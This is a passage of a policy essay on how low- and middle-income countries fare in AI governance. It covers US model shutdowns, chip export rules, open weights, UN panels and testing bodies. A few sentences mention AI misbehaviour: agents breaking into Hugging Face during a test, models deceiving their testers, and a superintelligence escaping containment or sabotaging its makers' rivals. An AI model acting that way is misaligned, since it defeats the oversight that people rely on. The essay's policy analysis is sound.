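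India was Anthropic's second-largest market. The day before the order, Tata Consultancy Services had announced plans to train 50,000 employees to use Anthropic's models. The Next Web's *Anthropic's model shutdown just handed India's sovereign AI movement its strongest argument* reports that the investor Mohandas Pai called for a national AI fund of about $5 billion a year. In rupees, that is nearly five times the total budget of the AI programme India approved in 2024. Sridhar Vembu, founder of the software company Zoho, wanted India to use smaller and open models instead, including Chinese ones.

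The shutdown did limited damage. Customers had been using Fable for three days, they could go back to older models, and Americans lost it too. It is better evidence of who controls access than of the harm a long interruption would do. The talks that restored access in June were between one company and one government, and users in Cape Town had no say in them. If the United States cut off every American model for a year, a health ministry that had tested one as a medical assistant in Swahili would have to find a replacement and repeat the tests.

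Rich countries also felt exposed. *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026) describes European politicians demanding AI that Washington could not switch off. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab told Nolan that shutdown orders might give the United States more leverage at first but encourage its allies to depend on it less. Poorer countries have the same incentive to reduce their dependence, but less money to do so.

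### Licences for chips

A country can protect itself from another shutdown by running models on its own computers, but the US also controls exports of the best chips for this. By November 2026, sellers already needed a US licence to send advanced AI chips to about 40 countries, according to The Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026). A rule that took effect on 19 November added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. The US government thinks chips sold to these countries may end up in China.

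Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the new licence requirement exempts sales to qualifying companies with headquarters in the United States, as long as the seller reports them. An American cloud company could therefore equip a data centre in São Paulo without a licence, while a Brazilian university buying the same chips would need one. The university might well get the licence, but the rule still makes it easier for Brazil to rent computing power from American companies than to own it, which leaves the country more exposed to US government decisions.

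The rule also covers what data centres do with their chips. Anywhere in the world, sellers need a licence to supply a data centre that gives Chinese companies more than a set amount of computing power, roughly that of 760 NVIDIA H100 chips. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) notes that the licence requirement can apply to chips already installed. If a data centre in Malaysia later rented that much capacity to a Chinese company, its owner would need American permission.

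From Washington's point of view, this closes a gap. Graylin and colleagues report that Chinese companies still train their most advanced models largely on foreign chips, which they reach through partners abroad. The Malaysian owner, however, loses a large customer because of a dispute between two other countries. The effect could also spread to countries not on the list. Brazil's national AI plan supports 100 joint research projects with partners in Latin America and Africa, according to Chatham House, and some of those partners may depend on Brazilian computers.

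The new rule is narrower in one respect than the policy it replaced. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that the new rule formally ended a 2025 Biden administration rule that required licences worldwide, which the Trump administration had never enforced. The safety case for chip controls rests on the argument, made by Dario Amodei and others, that an American lead gives careful companies time to take precautions. If those companies use the lead only to go faster, the controls will have hurt Brazil and Malaysia without making anyone safer.

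### Open weights as a way out

Open-weight models offer poorer countries another way to avoid a shutdown. The leading ones are Chinese, and they are cheap. In June, DeepSeek charged $3.48 per million output tokens for V4 Pro, while Anthropic charged $50 for Fable 5 (Gordon, 2026, *Anthropic's Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI*). At those prices, a farm advice service that produced 100 million tokens a month would pay $348 a month for DeepSeek's model and $5,000 for Anthropic's. V4 performed about as well as the leading American models of February and March, and DeepSeek estimated that it was three to six months behind the best.

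Many developers think this is good enough. In July, Chinese open-weight models took the top five places on OpenRouter, a marketplace that offers developers hundreds of models (Axios, *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency*, 2026). Its customers are not typical of AI users, and they reach the models over the internet instead of downloading them, so a host could still cut them off. But when the weights are public, another host can offer the same model, so a customer doesn't have to settle for a worse one as the Cape Town developer did.

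Open weights also let local developers adapt a model to Amharic or to a country's medical guidelines without asking its maker. This matters most where a foreign company sees too few customers to do the work itself.

The main argument against open weights is that nobody can recall them. Lutnick's letter took effect within hours because Anthropic controlled the computers running Fable. If Anthropic had published the weights, the letter could at most have stopped further distribution. Anyone who had already downloaded the model could have kept it, removed its safeguards and shared it. The ability to switch a model off worldwide made the Cape Town developer feel powerless, but a safety agency would want that ability if a model turned out to help people make biological weapons.

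Poorer countries would share that danger, and many have weaker defences against it. Openly releasing a model that is six months behind the best adds less danger than releasing the best one, because other models already have similar abilities and defenders have had some time to prepare. But models six months behind keep improving too, so at some point a model well behind the best could be too dangerous to release.

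### Beijing's draft controls

Access to Chinese models also depends on government policy. On 16 October, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) explains that developers would need a licence to export a model's weights if the model was trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, has at least two trillion parameters, or ranks in the world's top ten for certain abilities. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) names Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max as models above the parameter threshold.

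Foreigners could still use restricted models through apps, websites and online services, but installing one on a foreign company's servers would count as an export. If China enforced this strictly, foreign customers could lose the option of running these models on their own servers and be left with online access, which the supplier can switch off. A ministry in Jakarta would then depend on a foreign government for continued access, whether it chose American or Chinese AI.

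The draft has large exceptions. It does not cover technology that is already public, and it promises automatic licences for open-source exports. Shivam (2026) reports in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* that people could keep using models they have already downloaded. He also quotes Alex Colville of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, who thinks the rules could delay or prevent partnerships with foreign cloud companies and finds the promise of automatic licences unclear.

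China's commerce ministry says it wants to prevent attacks on critical infrastructure and keep AI under human control, though it may also want to keep valuable technology at home. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that exporters already have to register some transfers while the government finishes the rules. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still described the export controls as a proposal on 3 December, more than two weeks after the public consultation closed.

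Commercial interest may protect open models better than any promise. The heads of Chinese AI laboratories told Graylin that the government had not pressed them to stop publishing weights, and a growing share of the laboratories' income comes from abroad. But he suspects openness may not last as long as they believe. A company that publishes its weights to win customers could stop once it has enough customers.

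### What a year's delay might cost

Pacing and prohibition would delay the most advanced models for everyone. A simple calculation, using illustrative numbers rather than estimates, shows what would make such a delay worthwhile.

Suppose a one-year delay costs a country a share *b* of one year's welfare, where "welfare" covers health and other things people value as well as income. In return, the delay lowers the probability of a catastrophe by Δp. The catastrophe would cost *L* years of welfare, so the expected gain is Δp × *L*. The delay is worthwhile if that gain is larger than *b*, or in other words if:

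Δp > *b* ÷ *L*

Let *L* be 50, roughly the number of years a young adult might have left. If the delay means losing 1% of a year's welfare, it has to reduce the risk by more than 0.01 ÷ 50, or 0.02 percentage points. If the loss is 5%, the threshold is 0.1 percentage points, so a fall in the risk from 10% to 9.9% would just offset the loss.

The same formula works for other lengths of delay if the yearly loss stays constant.

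| Length of delay | Risk reduction needed if each year costs 1% | Risk reduction needed if each year costs 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 0.005 percentage points | 0.025 percentage points |
| 1 year | 0.02 percentage points | 0.1 percentage points |
| 20 years | 0.4 percentage points | 2 percentage points |

The last row probably understates the cost of a long ban, because people would be giving up increasingly capable AI. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 10% might still accept any delay in the table, but someone who puts it at 0.01% should reject even the one-year delay, since removing the whole risk would not justify it. Much of the disagreement about delay is therefore about the size of the danger, which the formula can't determine.

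Poverty may raise *b*. An extra $100 a year adds 10% to an income of $1,000 but 0.2% to an income of $50,000. If AI can do the work of the doctors and teachers that poorer countries lack, as the World Bank hopes, a year without it could mean more deaths. The Irish Times' *West fears AI may kill us all* describes hopes that developing countries could use AI to skip whole stages of development, as many did when they adopted mobile phones without building landlines first. A delay could postpone a large gain for these countries.

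Poor access lowers *b*, because a delay can take away only the benefits that people would have received. Suppose advanced AI could improve welfare by 5%, but bad connections and a shortage of trained staff meant that only a fifth of the improvement would reach people that year. Then *b* would be 1%. A slowdown at the frontier would also leave existing models in place, including the ones behind most of the World Bank's examples. Poorer countries might lose benefits later, though, because cheap open models tend to follow the frontier by some months, and delaying the frontier would probably delay them too.

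The formula treats the delay's effect on risk as known, but nobody has measured it, and a delay that only careful companies observed could increase the risk. The formula also leaves out future generations, who would make *L* much larger if they counted, and any harm that a delay would prevent or postpone, such as job losses in Manila's call centres. If that harm were large enough, counting it would make *b* negative, and the country would gain from waiting even if there were no risk of catastrophe.

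A single value of *b* also doesn't show how the losses from a delay are distributed. Everyone shares the lower risk of extinction, but a patient who dies waiting for a new treatment loses far more from the delay than a healthy person with savings. A worldwide average could make the losses look small even if they were large for the poorest countries. If rich countries wanted a delay mostly for their own safety, they could compensate those countries, for example by paying for medical tools that don't need frontier models.

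The formula also distinguishes slowing AI down from restricting who may have it. An export control that denies a model to Kenya while its developer keeps developing AI at full speed harms Kenya without delaying superintelligence. Unless the control reduces the risk in some other way, such as by keeping the model from people who would use it to attack hospitals, Δp is zero and no value of *L* can justify the control.

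### Restraint in exchange for access

Governments have faced a similar problem with nuclear technology. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, most countries promised not to acquire nuclear weapons. In return, the treaty recognised their right to peaceful nuclear technology and called for the fullest possible exchange of equipment and knowledge. The five countries that had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 could keep their weapons but promised to negotiate towards disarmament. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency check that countries without nuclear weapons do not divert nuclear material to weapons.

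A similar bargain for AI might offer poorer countries dependable access to useful models in exchange for a promise not to train dangerous ones. This would be better than what they have now, since in June the United States offered no access and didn't ask for a promise. One part of the bargain has some support in China, where several people told Graylin, unprompted, that they would like an international standard for safety evaluation modelled on the nuclear agency's.

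The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty also shows what could go wrong. India never joined, objecting that the treaty permanently divided the world into countries allowed to have nuclear weapons and countries forbidden to. Of the five countries allowed to have them, four have reduced their arsenals since the Cold War and China has enlarged its own, but all five still have nuclear weapons more than half a century after the treaty took effect. In 1995 the members extended the treaty indefinitely, so countries without weapons can no longer use an expiry date to press for disarmament. Brazil or Nigeria could reasonably ask what would happen if the leading AI countries were as slow to keep their side of a bargain.

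The draft treaty to halt superintelligence looks fairer, because its limits on training would also apply to the United States and China. But it would let people keep using existing models, including American and Chinese ones trained above the limit. Brazil could never legally train a model to match those, so the treaty would preserve the American and Chinese lead. Amodei's plan for pacing openly aims to keep the United States and its allies ahead.

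The comparison with nuclear weapons fails in several ways that matter to poorer countries. Inspectors can measure the difference between uranium for most power stations, which is enriched to about 5%, and uranium for weapons, which is typically enriched to about 90%. There is no similar measure to separate AI models that can design vaccines from those that can design diseases. Giving up advanced AI could also slow a country's growth, while giving up nuclear weapons does little economic harm. And a government that stole a model could copy it as often as it liked, which it couldn't do with a stolen bomb, so restraint would be harder to enforce.

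Access to AI would also be easier to cut off than access to nuclear power. A country that has a reactor and stored fuel can keep running it for some time after a quarrel with its supplier, but it can't stockpile a model that it uses over the internet. A promise of access would be of little use unless it included copies of the model's weights or a supplier that no single government could command.

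Inequality could become permanent if a few countries built a superintelligence that obeyed them. They would have a strong reason to stop anyone else from building one, and might be able to do so by disabling rival projects or controlling the supply of chips. Unlike the nuclear powers, which restricted access to a means of destruction, they would be restricting access to the main source of new inventions. Everyone else might receive medicines and machines, and might even be rich by today's standards, but would have to accept whatever terms those countries set. Yoshua Bengio told *Fortune* that he did not want a world in which two dominant powers each controlled a part of it.

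This argument assumes that the builders could control their superintelligence, which may be false. If containment failed, they would be no safer than the countries they had shut out. It also assumes that their lead would last, although Chinese open-weight models are now only months behind the best American ones. A superintelligence might preserve that lead, though, by sabotaging its makers' competitors. Sharing the technology widely would prevent a monopoly but make containment much harder, since every new owner would have to succeed at it. A universal ban would avoid both problems, but poorer countries would have to trust the United States and China to obey it.

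## What influence do low- and middle-income countries have?

Low- and middle-income countries have a lot of influence over what international meetings on AI discuss, but very little over what American and Chinese companies build. They can outvote the United States at the United Nations, but no UN body can inspect a model or stop a training run. Some of them have customers, data centre sites or minerals that AI companies want, which they have so far mostly used to attract investment.

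### From Bletchley Park to New Delhi

Governments have held four large AI summits since 2023, and their titles show how the agenda changed. Britain hosted the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, South Korea hosted the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, France hosted the AI Action Summit in February 2025, and India hosted the AI Impact Summit in February 2026.

Britain chose to focus the Bletchley summit on extreme risks from the most advanced AI. *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes this as a complement to the UN, the G20 and other forums, which were already discussing AI's social effects and how to share its benefits. Poorer countries took part from the beginning. Brazil, India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda were among the 28 countries that signed a declaration warning of potentially catastrophic harm.

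In Seoul, governments added innovation and inclusion to the agenda, and 16 companies promised to publish plans for managing severe risks. Ten rich countries and the EU also agreed to create a network of AI safety institutes. By the Paris summit, safety had become a minor theme. The US vice-president, JD Vance, said he had not come to talk about it, and the United States and Britain declined to sign the final declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI.

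New Delhi was the summit's first host in the Global South (UN Geneva, 2026), and India made development the main theme. Tudor (2026), in *SA can do much more than merely take a seat*, reports that 92 countries and organisations endorsed the New Delhi declaration. He calls it the broadest consensus on AI to date but points out that it is voluntary.

India also got promises from AI companies. Major developers agreed to share data on how people use their models and to develop tests of how well the models perform in different languages, according to Digital Watch's *Towards a Safer South Launching the Global South AI Safety Research Network* (2026). These promises are also voluntary, but they address models' weaker performance in some languages, which matters far more in Addis Ababa than in London.

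India was only partly responsible for moving the summits away from catastrophic risk, since the change was well under way in Paris. The change also had a drawback for poorer countries, because other forums already dealt with AI and development, whereas Bletchley had given heads of government a rare meeting devoted to extreme risks. A Kenyan minister who wants a say on loss of control now receives more invitations, but there are fewer meetings on that subject.

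### Forty experts and two days in Geneva

The UN's scientific panel on AI has a broad membership, though its role is narrow. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) provides for 40 members, who serve as individuals for three years, and allows no more than two to share a nationality or an employer. It also requires one co-chair from a developed country and one from a developing country. The current co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, from Canada, and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines.

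The panel reviews existing research and publishes one summary report a year, which can inform policy but not prescribe it. It can't require companies to share information. Its mandate excludes military AI, so it can't examine autonomous weapons, which are among the likelier ways for advanced AI to harm people in poor countries.

About 17 of the panel's 40 members come from low- and middle-income countries, including eight from Africa and two from China, based on the list in IISD (2026). That is a modest share for countries with more than four-fifths of the world's people. But even without China, these countries hold over a third of the seats, which is much larger than their share of leading computing power, since all countries other than the United States and China together have only 10% of it.

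Developing countries did not get everything they wanted when governments designed the UN's AI panel. Tony Oweke, who negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 of them, describes the bargaining in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (2026). His bloc wanted governments to have some role in guiding the panel and a larger one in nominating experts. Rich countries strongly opposed any channel for government influence. Nearly everyone agreed that the panel should be independent of large technology companies, yet four of its 40 members work mainly for American ones.

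Developing countries had the votes to create the UN's AI panel, but they could not make the United States, which has most of the world's AI computing power, cooperate with it. The UN's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* (2026) records that 117 countries voted to appoint the panel's members, with only the United States and Paraguay against. AP (2026) quotes the American delegate as saying her country would "not cede authority over AI to international bodies" that authoritarian regimes might influence.

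The panel presents its report at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, an annual UN meeting that lasts up to two days. The first took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, with El Salvador and Estonia as co-chairs. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* (2026) reports more than 3,000 participants and delegations from 163 countries. The co-chairs had earlier given a figure of 2,200 people from over 100 countries, according to the Global Network Initiative's *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026). By either count, most countries were represented.

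The co-chairs' summary, reproduced in the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, identifies four areas of "emerging convergence". The first is that AI holds great promise if people weigh its risks and countries gain both access to it and the capacity to use it. The others are that gaps in computing power, data and skills determine who benefits, that human rights need protection, especially children's, and that nobody can govern AI alone. The list, which does not include loss of control, is close to what governments had asked for in the UN's consultation, where they ranked capacity-building first.

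A co-chairs' summary is not binding. The next co-chairs, from South Korea and Saint Kitts and Nevis, have a slightly stronger task. They must hold talks in which governments try to agree on "common understandings" about priorities for governing AI. These will feed into a wider UN review of digital policy, in which the General Assembly may also decide whether to continue the panel and the Dialogue. The review falls in the session that begins in September 2027, so both could end after only two Dialogues.

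Chatham House thinks the Dialogue can do most for countries outside the contest between the United States and China. In Geneva, Costa Rica suggested "minimum viable interoperability" by 2027, which would include shared terms, comparable risk categories, compatible incident reports and tests in many languages. If Brazil and Ghana used the same form to report that a medical chatbot had given dangerous advice, each could learn from the other's cases without needing permission from the United States or China.

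### A fund without a treasury

UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for a $3 billion Global Fund on AI at the New Delhi summit (UN News, *From India, Guterres calls for $3 billion fund*, 2026). The fund would pay for skills, data and affordable computing power in developing countries (UN India).

The largest American cloud companies are projected to invest $3 billion about every 34 hours in 2026, so the $3 billion fund could not make Africa a competitor in building frontier models. But it could pay for a testing institute the size of Britain's for 37 years.

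All the proposed funding sources are voluntary. Digital Watch's *UN Secretary-General report outlines voluntary financing options for AI capacity building* mentions contributions from cryptocurrency exchanges, partnerships with development banks, bonds backed by donors' pledges, and debt forgiveness for countries that spend the savings on AI capacity. Debt forgiveness might suit heavily indebted governments best, but creditors would have to agree. The South Centre (2026), an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries, told the Geneva meeting that commitments on AI need financing and measurable progress.

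### China's new organisation

On 16 July, ten days after the Dialogue opened, 29 countries signed the founding agreement of the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai, where it will have its headquarters. Graylin and colleagues report that the founders include Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan, Laos, Kazakhstan, Russia and Venezuela, but no major Western democracy. Xi Jinping announced 5,000 training places over five years for people from developing countries, along with cooperation centres for Southeast Asia and the African Union.

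Some observers see WAICO as a rival to the UN. They think China wants to set technical standards and make other countries dependent on its technology before the UN produces anything binding. They also think Western democracies were left out deliberately. Others see WAICO as complementary, because it offers training and access to computing power, which the Global Fund would also provide. Guterres attended the signing, which suggests he did not want to treat it as hostile.

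Graylin thinks the first group is right about China's intentions and the second is right about the work WAICO will do. That seems plausible, and the government of Laos, for example, may not care much about the intentions if the training is good. So far the offer is small. If the 5,000 training places were shared equally among about 130 low- and middle-income countries, each would get around eight a year. Members' influence will depend on whether they can shape standards that China also has to follow. Otherwise, WAICO will mainly be a Chinese aid programme.

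### Who gets to test models

A country that can't test AI has to trust somebody else's results. Four existing or proposed bodies could let poorer countries take part in testing.

| Body | Members | Status in December 2026 | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| International network of AI safety institutes | Mostly rich countries, and Kenya | Working since November 2024 | Access to unreleased models depends on companies |
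| Global South Network for Trustworthy AI | Research and civil society groups in Asia, Africa and Latin America | Launched in February 2026 | No official powers |
| African Union safety institute | African governments | Proposed by Liz Orembo | No agreed budget or staff |
| BRICS evaluation mechanism | BRICS governments | Proposed by Cyril Ramaphosa | Would judge the products of its own largest member |

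Philip Thigo, Kenya's special envoy on technology, said in February that his country was the only one from the Global South in the network of AI safety institutes. Singapore, which some writers count in the Global South, also belongs, but it is rich. Membership gives Kenya contacts and a chance to influence how others test, but not the means to do much testing itself. Orembo says the country still needs the technical capacity to evaluate imported frontier models and contribute its own tests.

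The Global South Network for Trustworthy AI focuses on problems that laboratories in rich countries are likely to miss. At its launch in New Delhi, Rachel Sibande of the Gates Foundation gave the example of a pregnant woman telling a chatbot that her waters have broken. In some local languages, the phrase for this literally means "thrown away water", so the chatbot might not recognise an emergency. The network's first projects include tests in several languages, a classification of harms to women, an assessment of AI tools for clinicians, and guidance for governments that buy AI.

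Language coverage will be hard to achieve. Chenai Chair, of the Masakhane African Language Hub, said that Africa has more than 2,000 documented languages and that her organisation works on 50. Balaraman Ravindran, whose centre at the Indian Institute of Technology in Madras helped found the network, said that several AI safety networks were starting at once and asked them to coordinate instead of competing. Amir Banifatemi, of the technology company Cognizant, raised a more basic problem: companies face "no penalty" for being unsafe. Digital Watch reports that he thought changing this would require regulation.

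Orembo would pool Africa's few specialists in an institute run through the African Union, because most of the continent's 54 countries could not staff one alone. The institute could start by testing models that are already on the market and open-weight models, which it could do without any company's permission. Such tests could find the translation failures and other deployment risks she cares about, but the institute would need a developer's cooperation to check whether an unreleased model deceives its testers.

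Ramaphosa proposed his international evaluation body to the BRICS summit in September. According to SAnews, he said it was needed because technology must never move "beyond our capacity to understand it, supervise it and control it". Chinese and Indian experts would give the body far more technical strength than an African institute would have alone. The biggest problem is that American companies are unlikely to give unreleased models to a group that includes China and Russia, and US export controls might forbid it. China would also help to judge its own companies.

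South Africa's authority on AI policy is also weakened by its record at home, where it withdrew its draft AI policy because of invented citations. iAfrica reports that an expert panel led by Benjamin Rosman of the University of the Witwatersrand is redrafting it. The withdrawal doesn't make the BRICS proposal wrong, but other governments will expect South Africa to show that it can evaluate AI before it helps to run an international evaluator.

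### Data centres, human feedback and diplomacy

Abungu and colleagues argued in 2023 that researchers were wrong to treat the Global South as a bystander in preventing an AI catastrophe. They claimed that some of these countries could matter in four ways: they could host the computers that train advanced AI, supply people who give models feedback, be home to developers who modify open models, and help make international rules. They made the first three conditional on how the industry developed, so those claims can now be checked.

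Hosting data centres gives a country some power to obstruct AI development, but much less to direct it. The United States extended its chip licensing to countries such as Malaysia and Brazil in November, which suggests that important models could be trained there. Malaysia can refuse to let a company train a dangerous model on its territory, but the company can then go elsewhere. The new rule also weakens these countries' control, since a country like Malaysia may now need American permission for projects it wants to allow.

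The claim about human feedback is now the most out of date. In 2023, developers relied heavily on people, many of them in Kenya, India and the Philippines, to rate models' answers. Companies still use human raters, but they also train models on tasks that a computer can check, such as writing a working program or a valid proof, and they use AI to judge other AI. If Kenya imposed strict safety conditions on rating work, a developer could move the work to another country or automate more of it, and the workers might lose the most.

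The argument that open models give low- and middle-income countries influence has become stronger, because the best open models are now only months behind the leading closed ones. A developer in Lagos or São Paulo could remove a model's safeguards or add dangerous abilities. This makes Nigeria and Brazil important to anyone who wants worldwide rules, since one badly governed country could undermine the rest. This influence is uncomfortable, though, because other countries might respond either by offering help with enforcement or by cutting off access.

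Developing countries have more influence through diplomacy, and Abungu and colleagues base their case on what these countries have achieved in other negotiations. In 2001, African governments, Brazil, India and others won a declaration at the World Trade Organization that patent rules should not prevent countries from protecting public health. The declaration strengthened their legal position in making or buying cheaper copies of patented medicines, including HIV drugs.

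But the conditions that helped developing countries in 2001 are largely missing for AI. The World Trade Organization works by consensus, and rich countries wanted every member's agreement to start a new round of trade talks. In the UN's AI bodies, developing countries have nothing comparable to withhold from the United States. Indian companies could also make the medicines, but they can't copy an AI model whose developer keeps its weights secret. To use the same tactic, developing countries would have to link AI to something rich countries want from them.

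Influence over the rules may not make AI safer, either. Abungu and colleagues consider a scenario in which Global South governments decide that highly capable AI is essential to their development and use the same votes and coalitions to resist limits on it. BRICS leaders' insistence that every country has a right to develop AI suggests this is a real possibility.

### Markets and minerals

*The Essential Convergence* (2026), by the Strategic Foresight Group, a think tank in Mumbai, proposes that countries use their influence as AI's customers. Under "demand-side governance", countries that import AI would set safety conditions for using it. They could require risk assessments and certificates, make suppliers carry insurance, or refuse to buy AI for public services if it fails a test.

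Small countries could try to get foreign companies to follow their rules by acting together, as the EU already does. Suppose a developer earns $2 million a year in profit from each of 15 countries, and meeting a safety rule would cost it $20 million a year. It would leave if only one country adopted the rule. It would stay if all 15 adopted the same rule and accepted the same test, because leaving would save $20 million but lose $30 million in profit.

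India, Anthropic's second-largest market, may be large enough to act alone. South Africa has a different advantage, because Chinese and American companies are competing for its business. *South Africa Has AI Leverage. Its Draft Policy Leaves It Unused* (Adams, 2026) reports that Huawei has offered DeepSeek's model with its own cloud services, sometimes at a discount of more than 90%. Microsoft plans to spend another $300 million in the country by the end of 2027. Adams argues that South Africa should decide what it wants in return for market access. The article appeared in April, three days before the government withdrew the draft policy Adams criticised.

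Demand-side rules work best against deployment risk. A health ministry can refuse to buy a chatbot that mistranslates diagnoses, and a developer that wants the contract has a reason to fix it. But the agents that broke into Hugging Face were running in OpenAI's own test, before anyone could have bought them. Import rules also can't keep out an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. The report recommends combining these measures with a global compact on extreme risks. ICT4Peace's *New Report Finds Emerging AI Safety Convergence* (2026) says the compact is meant to prevent AI that enables weapons of mass destruction or permanently escapes human control. This would again require the United States and China to take part.

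At the report's launch in Geneva, a panel also discussed using minerals to bargain for fair deals and keep out dangerous models. Some countries' large shares of key minerals make this look promising. Adams says South Africa has about 88% of the world's platinum-group metal reserves, and CITP, a British trade policy research centre, says the Democratic Republic of the Congo accounts for about 70% of cobalt and Indonesia for more than 45% of nickel.

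Much of this leverage belongs to whoever processes the metal. China refines 65–70% of the world's cobalt, so a Congolese embargo would hit Chinese refineries first. Cobalt and nickel also go mostly into batteries and steel, and are much less important for chips. Some advanced chips do need gallium, but China produces 98% of it, according to *AI Governance and the Geopolitics of Extraction*. The platinum-group metals in data centres' hard drives are a more plausible source of leverage, but each drive uses very little. A manufacturer could pay several times the usual price or build up a stockpile, while South African miners lost their jobs.

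Mineral exporters can still get concessions, as Indonesia did when it banned exports of raw nickel ore in 2020 and Chinese companies built smelters there. Ramaphosa wants something similar, and told the BRICS summit that countries should process minerals where they mine them. This creates another difficulty with using minerals to influence AI, because a government that uses its bargaining power to get safety tests for American models can't also use it to get a refinery, which would provide jobs for voters.

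### Why coalitions are hard to hold together

In the example of the 15 countries, the developer could offer a cheap subscription for schools or a small data centre to any country that drops the rule. If six countries accepted, the remaining nine would be worth only $18 million a year to the developer, less than the cost of compliance, and it would leave them. Each government can foresee this, so each has a reason to accept an offer before the others do.

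The United States and China make such offers on a larger scale. Among BRICS members, India has signed a declaration under the American-led Pax Silica, while Brazil and Indonesia have joined China's WAICO. The United States is also organising mineral buyers and suppliers into a club called FORGE, according to the British Academy's *Fragmentation Securitisation and Interdependencies in the Global Economy*. A government that depends on one of these groups for chips or investment will think carefully before joining a coalition that makes demands on the country leading that group.

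At the UN, China works with the Group of 77, the main bloc of developing countries, which gives the group's proposals more weight. But China also sells AI to these countries. A coalition that includes China will find it easier to criticise American chip controls than to demand that DeepSeek, a Chinese company, submit to an outside audit.

The other members also want different things. India wants to build its own models, Malaysia wants to fill its data centres, and Malawi may mainly want cheap tools that work in Chichewa. A limit on training would set India back somewhat but barely affect Malawi. Small governments also have few AI specialists to send to the summits, the UN Dialogue, WAICO and the safety networks. The Global Network Initiative reports that participants who met after the Geneva Dialogue asked for more openness about who shapes its agenda and for more than symbolic inclusion.

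Narrower coalitions have a better record. Since the late 1970s, governments in Latin America and the Caribbean have bought vaccines together through a fund run by the Pan American Health Organization. Every member wants vaccines, gets a lower price immediately, and would probably pay more if it left. African health ministries could buy medical AI this way, and require suppliers to pass tests in local languages before bidding. This would give the ministries some control over the products they use, but not over the models that American and Chinese companies train and test before selling anything.
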